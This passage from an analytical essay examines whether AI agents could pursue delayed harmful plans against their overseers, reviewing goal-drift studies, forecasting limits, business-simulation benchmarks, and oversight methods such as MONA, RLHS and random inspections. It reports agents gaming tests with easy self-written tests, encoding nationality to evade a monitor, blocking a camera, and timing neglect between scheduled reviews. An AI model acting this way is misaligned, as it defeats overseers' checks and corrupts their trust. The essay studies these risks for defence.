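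In July 2026, some OpenAI agents gave up their own chances of success to help others, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. This is stronger evidence than answers to a questionnaire, and it could mean that the agents cared about results beyond their own runs. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports a rival explanation from the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to achieve objectives together, so a trained habit of cooperation could produce the same sacrifices.

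### Agents that lose hold of a goal

To deceive patiently, an agent must also keep the same goal for a long time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that managed a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, while news articles and emails from investors and staff favoured another, such as lowering carbon emissions. No message told the agent to change its goal. The drift score was the drop in the proportion of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with when nobody pressed it to do otherwise. A drop from 80 to 60 percent, for example, would give a score of 0.2.

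All four models drifted to some degree. When the instructions stated the profit goal without special emphasis, drift scores over 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to a strongly worded goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the record.

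In the same simulation, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 quarters in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. When newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the experiments.

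One of the failures looks much more like habit than a change of goal. The agents had instructions to reduce emissions for a while and then switch to profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, many newer models could identify the current goal and spent new money on profitable shares, but they did not sell the low-emission shares they had inherited.

Another experiment tested whether agents would give up a goal when told to. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. They were more likely copying their earlier actions than holding on to the original goal, at least in the case of Qwen3-235B, which had been just as ready to continue another model's mistakes. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned first usually adopted the new goal.

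Inherited drift could cause delayed harm at the retailer. Suppose the retailer replaced its agent with a better model in June. The new agent would read three months of logs with no backup tests and might skip the tests too, even if it would have run them had it started with an empty log. Replacing an agent removes whatever goals it had, but the new agent can pick up its habits from the logs. The effect varies with the setting, though, and an earlier agent's record had a quite different influence when Menon and colleagues tried similar experiments in a simulated emergency room.

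*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in long conversations, and that reminding a model of its goal lowered the level. For example, if an agent corrected half of its existing drift at every turn and added 0.1 of new drift, the total would settle at 0.2. If a reminder halved the new drift, the total would settle at 0.1.

Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to hold on to a goal currently limits the risk of deception, and that this limit would not apply to agents more resistant to drift. Such resistance would help honest agents stay on task, but it would also help a dishonest agent wait until the checks are over.

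Drift is also weaker evidence against goals that come from training. In these experiments the goal was a few sentences in the agent's instructions, competing with a growing amount of other text. A goal that training had built into the model's parameters would be present at the start of every session, however much text the previous session had produced. The agent could still lose its plan. If it started each morning with a fresh conversation and a small notebook, as in SMB Bench, it might have the same goal in November as in March but no record of what it had been preparing.

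## How much advantage there is in planning further ahead

The fourth premise is that an agent could carry out a harmful plan in an uncertain world. Even if an agent kept the same distant goal for months, a change of staff or a software update could ruin its plan. If unexpected events ruin most long plans, an agent gains little by looking further ahead than its overseer.

### Barak and Edelman's argument

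Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argues that planning further ahead would probably not let AI take over the world. It calls a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A goal is long-term if nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until somebody has carried it out, as with a company's plan for the next decade. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many short-term jobs and that powerful AI with long-term goals may one day exist, but they argue that such a system would have to compete with people who had short-term AI tools of their own.

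Barak and Edelman imagine two firms. In one, a human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers, and the advisers justify each proposal by a measure the executive understands, such as market share. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that it can't explain briefly and that works only if the firm sticks with it to the end, like a queen sacrifice in chess. They expect the AI chief executive to have little advantage, if any.

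Their case depends on four assumptions:

- Extra ability to process information brings smaller returns at longer horizons, because the world becomes unpredictable.
- People will have short-term AI that is powerful enough to compete, partly because developers can extract useful parts from long-term systems.
- Reinforcement learning gets much harder as the reward moves further away.
- Training on short-term objectives doesn't generally produce long-term goals.

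The assumption about distant rewards has held up least well. If every action has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, an agent reaches a reward 100 steps away 37 percent of the time, but reaches one 1,000 steps away only once in about 23,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games when Barak and Edelman wrote, but developers now use it to train agents for long programming tasks. An agent with a 0.01 percent chance of a dead end per step would complete 1,000 steps 90 percent of the time, so distant rewards become easier to reach as agents become more reliable.

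Barak and Edelman illustrate the assumption about goals with an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own later work. It could accept a low score for writing one faulty test, then easily earn high scores on the later work. They think training that rewards each task separately rules this out. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues are a reason for more caution, because some of their agents gave up immediate reward for later reward despite a discount factor of zero.

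Software is also hard to call a short-term product. A reader who replied to the essay pointed out that good engineers need a long-term plan for a program's structure. The projects that adopted Cursor sped up at once, but the added complexity lasted, so a check on delivery would have missed part of the harm. An AI adviser could also justify plan B by its earnings of 12 a month. The essay therefore argues against deliberate long-term schemes but offers little protection from delayed harm caused by carelessness.

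### How quickly foresight fades

A better forecaster's advantage should first grow and then shrink with how far ahead they forecast, because almost anyone can predict whether the retailer will open tomorrow and nobody can predict its sales on a particular day in twenty years. Suppose an overseer's forecast for t days ahead has a fraction e^(−t/30) of the value of a perfect forecast, while an agent's has e^(−t/60).

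| Days ahead | Overseer | Agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 79 percent | 89 percent | 10 points |
| 42 | 25 percent | 50 percent | 25 points |
| 180 | 0.2 percent | 5 percent | 5 points |
| 365 | 0 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.2 points |

With these invented numbers, the agent's lead is greatest at about six weeks, shortly after a monthly review. So Barak and Edelman's argument could be right about ten-year schemes and still give little reason for confidence about a plan that runs a few weeks past a check.

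How far ahead people can make useful forecasts depends on the subject. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts for the next one, three or five years. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, or simple extrapolation on questions such as changes of leader. Open Philanthropy notes that many older long-range forecasts are too vague to score. However, Tetlock had also collected some precise forecasts for 25 years ahead.

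Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored these forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time earns 0.25. The "average rate" column gives the score for assigning every case the true overall frequency, which nobody could have known at the time.

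| Question | Years ahead | Average rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead over non-specialists was as large at 25 years as at ten. On borders, specialists were no more accurate than non-specialists over any period, and at 25 years both groups were only slightly more accurate than a forecast based on the average rate. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the causes of nuclear proliferation are better understood than those of border changes. They chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a chance, the samples were small, and the nuclear results depend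 on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The study is still evidence against the idea that useful foresight has a fixed limit of a few years.

A harmful plan can involve both kinds of question. If a storage failure has a 5 percent chance each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 64 percent. An agent could know this without being able to predict the month. It would need much harder forecasts to time the failure for just after a review, or to know whether a new head of engineering would ask about backups in October.

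These forecasters were all people. Giving AI models the same old questions would not be a fair test, because the models may have read the answers. In *CEO-Bench*, the simulated software company, Chen and colleagues asked agents each week to predict the company's cash balance four weeks later. In the early weeks, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 made much smaller errors than three weaker models. But the test included no human forecasters and no forecasts beyond four weeks, so it can't show whether an AI's lead over good human forecasters grows or shrinks as they predict further ahead.

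### An extra day of hurricane warning

Hurricane forecasting shows how much foresight a large improvement in AI can add. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain of one day that the company compares to about a decade of progress in meteorology. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times in November, gives the same figure.

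Modest gains in time are what one would expect where small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error e, the error doubles every D days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, then it stays useful for

T = D log₂(E/e)

days. Halving the starting error adds D days, however good the forecast already is. If D were one day, ten more days of warning would require a starting error about 1,000 times smaller. Weather scientists concluded in the 1960s that chaos would limit forecasts to about two weeks, according to an article republished by Portside. By the early 2000s, reliable forecasts still reached only about a week ahead.

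Within that limit, it isn't clear whether AI's lead shrinks as forecasts extend further ahead, because the evidence here covers only two storms. During Hurricane Erin in 2025, DeepMind's model did best at 72 hours or less (Fortune, 2025), although forecasts for three to five days ahead matter most for evacuations. A week before Hurricane Isaias formed in 2026, the model forecast that it could form, according to The Straits Times.

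Missing data can matter more than reasoning ability. *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* (Kieu, 2026) explains that AI weather models learned from decades of global records, but that detailed observations of storms over the open ocean are sparse. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to the highest category in 24 hours. An agent planning around its overseer could also lack data, because it may have no record of what the overseer is worried about or plans to check.

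The hurricane case also supports Barak and Edelman's assumption that people will have powerful AI tools. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) describes how the National Hurricane Center's staff blend AI and physics-based models and make the final forecast themselves. However, they learn within days which model was right. An overseer who relied on an AI adviser to judge a year-long plan would wait much longer to find out whether the advice was good and, unlike a forecaster, might also face attempts to mislead them.

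### Plans that need little prediction

Barak and Edelman are mostly thinking of an elaborate tree of moves and countermoves. Many long plans are simpler, because the planner can adjust along the way. Suppose a boat drifts one metre left or right at random every minute. After 100 minutes without steering, it will typically be about ten metres off course. If the pilot corrects the drift each minute, it will be one metre off. The pilot needs to know the destination and the current position, but doesn't have to predict the drift.

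Some agents already correct their plans as they go. In its best run in *CEO-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in the 500 days and wrote itself "if-then" plans for different outcomes. The XZ attacker likewise replaced the backdoor when testing tools reported errors. But correction works only if the planner notices the error while it can still be undone. Overseers can change course too, and may do so because of something the agent's corrections revealed.

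Uncertainty can also make general-purpose resources more attractive. Suppose ten futures are equally likely. An agent can prepare for one of them and gain 100 if it guesses right, or acquire computing capacity that is worth 20 in eight of them. Preparing for one future is worth 10 on average, and the capacity is worth 16. The less an agent can predict, the more reason it has to collect things that are useful in almost any future, such as money, access and trust. This is a serious gap in Barak and Edelman's argument, because the unpredictability they rely on doesn't make collecting these resources less useful.

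Claude Fable 5 tried something similar in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business from the testing company Andon Labs. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. That plan would be useful whatever customers wanted to buy next month. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulating others, and give the example of persuading a dog to give up a bone. But an agent may not need to be persuasive if months of good work earn it wider access.

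Small advantages can also compound. A business that grows 1 percent a week faster than an equal rival will be 68 percent larger after a year. To do this, it has to reinvest its gains, find room to grow and keep its rival from copying whatever works. An agent under supervision might meet none of these conditions, because its overseer can take back the extra capacity at any review.

Another reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long plan that works. That matters more if the AI can try repeatedly, but repeated attempts also give overseers more failures to notice. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and overseers notice a fifth of the failures and shut the AI down as soon as they notice one. The AI then has only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding before it is shut down.

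### A year of running a simulated business

Long business simulations test whether agents can keep a strategy going for months. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each job was simple, such as ordering stock or setting a price, but agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. The best models of the time beat the human baseline in some runs, though their results varied more than a person's would have.

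Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 in typical programming benchmarks, according to an Andon Labs talk at AI Engineer (2026). TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017 in early 2026. By August, Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 in a version with competing machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two results aren't directly comparable because the settings differ. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

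*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people. Each ran a simulated online shop for 365 days, choosing from 98,843 products based on records from a Chinese wholesale site. They started with 3,000 yuan, including a deposit, and could act every 12 simulated hours. Sales used up cash immediately, while refunds and bad reviews arrived later. The three human participants had never run an online shop. The table shows the human average and selected results for agents that had planning and memory tools. "Lowest activity" is the share of chances to act that the operator used in its least active 30 days.

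| Operator | Final net assets | Lowest activity |
|---|---|---|
| Human novices | 217,600 yuan | 100 percent |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 59,500 yuan | 22 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52,900 yuan | 66 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35,600 yuan | 32 percent |
| Fixed rules | 24,500 yuan | 100 percent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16,700 yuan | 33 percent |

The best agent, Qwen3.7-Max, made 27 percent as much as the average human novice. If growth had been steady, the novices' assets would have grown by 8.6 percent a week and the agent's by 5.9 percent. A small weekly difference, here in people's favour, thus adds up to a large gap over a year.

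Many agents lost by giving up or by acting on a mistaken belief for too long. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 of one run that its shop couldn't recover, and did nothing at 355 of its remaining 523 chances to act. Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products to three because it wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. On day 282, with 83 days left, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end of the simulation as day 285 and stopped filling empty places in the shop. *YC-Bench* (2026) exposes a related weakness with a simulated startup in which agents can see only the last 20 turns. Agents that don't write down which clients are hostile repeat costly mistakes.

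Persistence alone doesn't explain the gap. With simpler software around it, GPT-5.6 Sol used nearly every chance to act, yet finished with only 40,900 yuan. The novices were better than most agents at replacing popular but unreliable products with similar ones and at changing their stock with the seasons.

*CEO-Bench* suggests the same thing. Only three of 16 models ever finished a run with more than the starting million dollars, and even Claude Fable 5's best result, $12.6 million, fell short of the $15.8 million that a fixed set of rules earned. The rules had an advantage, because Chen and colleagues searched through many settings and reported the best. The agents also struggled over shorter horizons. When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished with more cash than it started with.

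These results count against the claim that agents can already carry out year-long plans better than people. But most of them come from mid-2026 models, and stronger models have since appeared. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models in a simulated coffee trade. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but the result compares AI agents only with each other, not with people.

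### How far apart people are, and how far agents could be

Differences in foresight among people seem limited. Tetlock and colleagues cite research in which training improved forecasting accuracy by 8 to 12 percent and selecting the best forecasters improved it by 25 to 40 percent, both on short-range questions. In their own study, averaging many people's forecasts also beat most individuals, with the largest benefit at 25 years. An overseer who is a mediocre forecaster can therefore make up part of the difference by averaging several colleagues' forecasts.

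Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army tests, in which male heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average man and doctors scored 1.2 above. Jaques assigned the longest time-spans to heads of large firms, but they apparently don't have the highest scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if raw information processing decided success at long-term planning, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about AI, because firms choose leaders for many other qualities and we can't infer from differences within the human range what happens far outside it.

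People can also often guess a rival's plan, because they have similar experience and limits. A fraud examiner can ask how he or she would have hidden the money. This ability doesn't protect people against chess programs, which even the best human players can no longer compete with. But in chess the whole board is visible, all the rules are known, and a program can practise against itself millions of times.

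An agent's advantage over its overseers would become that one-sided only if several things were true together. The agent's forecasts would have to remain useful well past the next check, over periods for which forecasts by people with AI tools were not useful. It would have to work reliably for months, which the agents in *MerchantBench* failed to do. Its overseers would also have to be unable to recognise the plan even with help. Barak and Edelman expect checking to be easier than discovery, as when undergraduates learn physics that took humanity thousands of years to find. That helps if the agent explains itself or another system works out what it is doing, but an agent with a secret plan wouldn't volunteer the explanation.

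Current evidence doesn't strongly support any of these conditions. METR's judgement tasks also suggest that agents are weaker where feedback is slow. More data could change this. DeepMind's model had thousands of past storms to learn from, while the retailer's agent has seen one head of engineering conduct eight reviews. If developers trained a model on records from thousands of companies, it could learn what overseers tend to check and what they tend to miss, using far more cases than any one overseer sees.

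## How overseers can judge consequences they cannot wait for

The fifth premise is that overseers can't make up for not seeing consequences in time. Owners of firms and funds respond to late consequences by deferring pay, clawing it back or asking to see a manager's investments. An AI agent has no pay to lose, but its overseers have options that employers lack. They can design its training so that only foreseen results count, or show evaluators a simulated future. They can also schedule inspections based on how quickly the agent could do lasting harm, and make it wait before any irreversible step.

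### Rewarding the overseer's forecast

Myopic training rewards each step only for its immediate result, not for what it makes possible later. This removes an agent's reason to set up a scheme that would succeed next month, but also its reason to do useful preparation. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have the overseer supply the missing foresight. After each action, the overseer estimates how much it will help with the rest of the task. Training adds this estimate, called the approval, to the action's immediate reward.

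| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Training score for the action at step t | rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | rₜ + Aₜ |
| Source of foresight | Rewards that later steps actually earn | The overseer's forecast at step t |

Here rₜ is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor and Aₜ the approval. Ordinary training credits actions with the later rewards they made possible, even if no one understood the connection. Under MONA, a later reward does not change the scores of earlier actions, so the agent gains nothing from a later result that the overseer did not foresee.

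MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved score through at least two steps that only work together. The retailer's agent could let a small fault develop in June and earn credit for repairing it in July. Ordinary training over both months would reinforce the neglect because it led to a good score in July. Under MONA, the agent's score for the neglect depends only on how the head of engineering judges it in June.

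The same rule leaves out later losses. MONA would have saved the order database only if the head of engineering had realised in March that skipping the backup tests was dangerous. MONA stops training from rewarding an agent for exploiting an overseer's blind spot, but the agent can still carelessly cause harm that the overseer doesn't foresee.

### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues ran two of their experiments on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. In one, the agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to consider whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests and simple programs that passed them. It scored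 well on its own tests and badly on a hidden set. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

Some invented scores show why. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 and easy ones 0.8, and the agent's program passes 60 percent of the thorough tests and all the easy ones. The researchers weighted the score for test-writing a tenth as much as the score for the program. In ordinary training without discounting, thorough tests lead to a total of 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and easy tests to 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, so the agent is rewarded more for writing easy tests. Under MONA, only the first step's reward counts when the agent writes the tests, so thorough tests earn more, at 0.09 against 0.08.

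This depends on thorough tests scoring at least slightly higher than easy ones. Filan, who interviewed the MONA researcher David Lindner for a podcast, pointed out that if both scored the same, MONA would give the agent no reason to avoid the easy tests. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably scored broader tests somewhat higher, much as a person would, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The experiment is therefore evidence that a slightly informed overseer can be enough, but it doesn't show what happens when the overseer can't tell thorough tests from easy ones.

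In the second test, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. By design, the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The agent gained one point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, so it could average at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality.

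Agents given ordinary training beat that limit while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had learned to hide nationality in the wording. In one example, the summary described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, these agents did much worse. MONA's agents reached roughly the 0.4 limit, and changing the nationality had no effect on their scores.

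The third test used a four-by-four grid on which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The agent earned one point for each box and lost 0.01 for any other move. The researchers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original team's released data that agents cheated 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA.

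On the grid, the researchers also varied how many steps of later reward counted in training, from one to 50. Cheating appeared once training counted enough steps for the agent to link blocking the camera to the extra point. A longer horizon generally gave better performance and more cheating, but there are exceptions. Suppose one path pays 1, then −10, then 100, while another pays −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts one step takes the first path. One that counts two steps takes the second, because 9 is better than −9, and ends up with −91. One that counts all three takes the first and earns 91.

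### What MONA does not prevent

An agent can still cheat within a single step. In the programming test, some agents wrote programs that listed each test's input with the expected answer, and the researchers had to penalize long programs to discourage this. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that such cheating is easier to detect and usually less harmful, because one step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer.

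The MONA paper also says the method comes with no guarantee. Each step toward a harmful result might happen to look best to the overseer. An agent might also have acquired goals that differ from its reward and choose an action that commits its later self to them. MONA removes the direct reward for long schemes, but an agent could come to want something beyond the overseer's check in other ways.

Developers could also restore that reward by accident if they add an outer loop that copies the best performers, like the one Krueger and colleagues used. A developer who trained ten agents with MONA and kept the one that earned the most over a year would be adding such a loop.

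### Where the approval comes from

The protection depends on keeping actual results out of the approval. In the safest version, overseers ask whether an action would help them if they had to finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to ask how useful the action is if the agent continues, because people can judge many plans they couldn't carry out. Overseers could also consult a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. But traders in the loan test might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and raise the approval of a summary the overseer would have rejected.

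Simulating the rest of the task is riskier. In another version of the loan test, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to take nationality into account. If the approval came from the real final result, MONA would be the same as ordinary training.

For the grid, the researchers calculated approval using a program that already did the job properly, which no real overseer would have, and then added random errors. Heavy errors made the task harder to learn with a horizon of one step, but with a somewhat longer horizon the agent could still do the job without cheating. Lindner told Filan that random errors are fairly harmless and that consistent bias could be worse. A head of engineering who never thinks about backups would be an example of an overseer with consistent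 bias.

Heath replaced the ideal approval with two simple statistical models, which estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the chance that it would lead to cheating. The approval was the difference between these two chances.

| Training on the grid | Cheated | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 percent | 7.7 percent |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0 percent | 99.9 percent |
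| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0 percent | 11.9 percent |

The last row is weak evidence of safety. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath notes this and adds that most of the new results come from single runs. Longer training might produce a capable and honest agent or bring the cheating back. The statistical models also had examples of the cheating to learn from, but MONA is meant to protect overseers from schemes they haven't thought of.

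### The dispute over lost performance

Farquhar and colleagues accept that agents trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than agents trained in the ordinary way. Their example comes from 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it.

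Filan thought this overstated the loss. The commentators found the move unusual but did not dismiss it, and he said that people who look about ten moves ahead can understand many of the strange openings found by Go programs. He suggested measuring how far an agent can surpass its overseer by training a Go program with approval from another program that plays only as well as a strong amateur. Lindner was optimistic about agents surpassing their overseers, because he often recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

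Farquhar and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the agent's total reward. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after taking over. The agent then always chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over next, and its total reward is at least as high as the expert's own. The proof assumes perfect training and accurate approval, and Heath's results suggest that accurate approval is hard to produce.

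A reader of the blog post worried that agents would learn to please the judges without getting anything done. One reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but would then see the mistake and approve going back. On this view, the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. The example works because the error shows up immediately and is easy to reverse.

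Even a small loss is worthwhile only if ordinary training would produce harmful schemes that overseers miss. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. But they worry that monitoring will stop working as agents improve, particularly if developers train agents against the monitor. In the loan test, ordinary training against a monitor produced agents that evaded it.

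Filan and Lindner disagreed about how often MONA would let a harmful plan through. MONA works if the overseer doesn't see that a strange action will pay off, or sees both the payoff and what is wrong with it. It fails if the overseer foresees the payoff but not the harmful way the agent will get it. For example, a new company structure might look profitable to an overseer who can't tell that the profit will come from fraud. Lindner thought this combination was unlikely. Filan thought it could easily arise when an agent sets up something that then pursues a target on its own, such as a company or another program.

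Overseers can't learn much from known incidents about how common undetected schemes are, because they have records only of the schemes somebody noticed. But a developer can roughly estimate how much MONA would have to lower the risk to be worth using. If an agent is worth $1 million a year and MONA lowers its value by 10 percent, MONA costs $100,000 a year. If an undetected scheme would cost $5 million, MONA is worth using when it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than two percentage points.

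### Showing evaluators a simulated future

Liang and colleagues take almost the opposite approach and let evaluators see an outcome before they judge. With their method, RLHS, the simulated shoppers rated a chatbot only after seeing how their purchase had turned out. Shoppers who rate it earlier have to predict whether they will be happy with a product, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. With RLHS, an exaggeration can still affect which product a shopper buys, but it can't change whether the product has the promised feature.

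Liang and colleagues also tested the finished chatbots on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with RLHS. They rated the service both before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. The last row gives the proportion of buyers who chose to return the product.

| | Immediate ratings | RLHS |
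|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64 percent | 23 percent |

An overseer who saw only the first row would have slightly preferred the worse chatbot. The effect also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model scored 0.44, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the model trained with RLHS scored 0.50.

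The simulation did not need to be very accurate. In one comparison, training on immediate ratings gave a real benefit of −0.71. RLHS raised it to 0.18 when a large model was the simulator and to 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model was. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by causing them.

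But the simulation has to include the relevant consequence. The shop simulation only had to look up whether a product had a particular feature. A simulation of the retailer's servers with no storage failures would make skipping backup tests look harmless, however many times the evaluator ran it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

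The simulation also has to run for long enough. If it stops after N steps, the results it leaves out can change the comparison between two agents by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards for one step. With γ = 0.99, a simulation of 100 steps leaves out up to 36 percent of the largest possible difference, and one of 459 steps leaves out about 1 percent. That may still be too much if the worst result is the loss of the whole database, because even 1 percent of such a range could outweigh the ordinary savings.

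Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes brings back multi-step reward hacking, as in their loan test with the fixed copy. They would keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with flattery in other ways. The better method probably depends on the agent. A shopping chatbot gives advice once and has little chance to prepare a scheme, so the customer's misplaced optimism is the main danger. An agent that runs a company's servers for a year has many more opportunities to influence what happens in the simulation.

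### Random and scheduled inspections

Both methods shape an agent during training, but overseers still have to decide when to inspect it once it is at work. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator who can learn a firm's quality only through costly inspections, while the firm benefits from a reputation for quality. Inspections inform the regulator and give the firm a reason to make an effort. The best policy is to inspect on a regular schedule if information matters most, or at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment, if incentives matter most.

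Suppose the head of engineering can do about one thorough inspection a month. If it is always on the first, it will never catch an agent that neglects the backups from the 2nd to the 28th and then repairs everything. If there is instead a 1 in 30 chance of an inspection each day, the chance of catching the same neglect is 60 percent. But random timing leaves some longer gaps. The latest inspection would be about 30 days old on average, compared with 15 under the monthly schedule, and there is a 5 percent chance of no inspection in any given 90 days.

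Scheduled inspections therefore suit a careless agent, whose mistakes stay in place until somebody looks, while random ones suit an agent that behaves differently when it expects a check. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of agent they have can combine the two. In an earlier draft, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2018) describe a policy that divides firms into those recently inspected and the rest, and inspects the rest at random. An overseer with many copies of an agent could divide and inspect the copies in the same way.

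The advantage of random inspections also depends on whether the inspector sticks to the plan. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find that regular inspections are best in a model where the agent is supposed to report its own failures and the inspector can't commit to a policy in advance. An inspector who expects good behaviour may be tempted to skip a random check to save resources. This should be less of a problem with AI agents, because a program can pick the dates at random and start the inspections without anyone's approval.

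The firms in these models care about the results of inspections. A random inspection will influence an AI agent only if the result affects its training or something else it acts to protect. The inspection must also cover the right things. A surprise review of the retailer's monthly figures would have been as useless as a scheduled one, but trying to restore a backup would have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

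### How quickly an agent could do lasting harm

Nuclear inspectors base how often they check on how long a violation would take to become dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. In its safeguards glossary, it estimates each material's "conversion time", which is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

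| Diverted material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Compounds, unused mixtures and scrap containing these | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, or thorium | 3 to 12 months |

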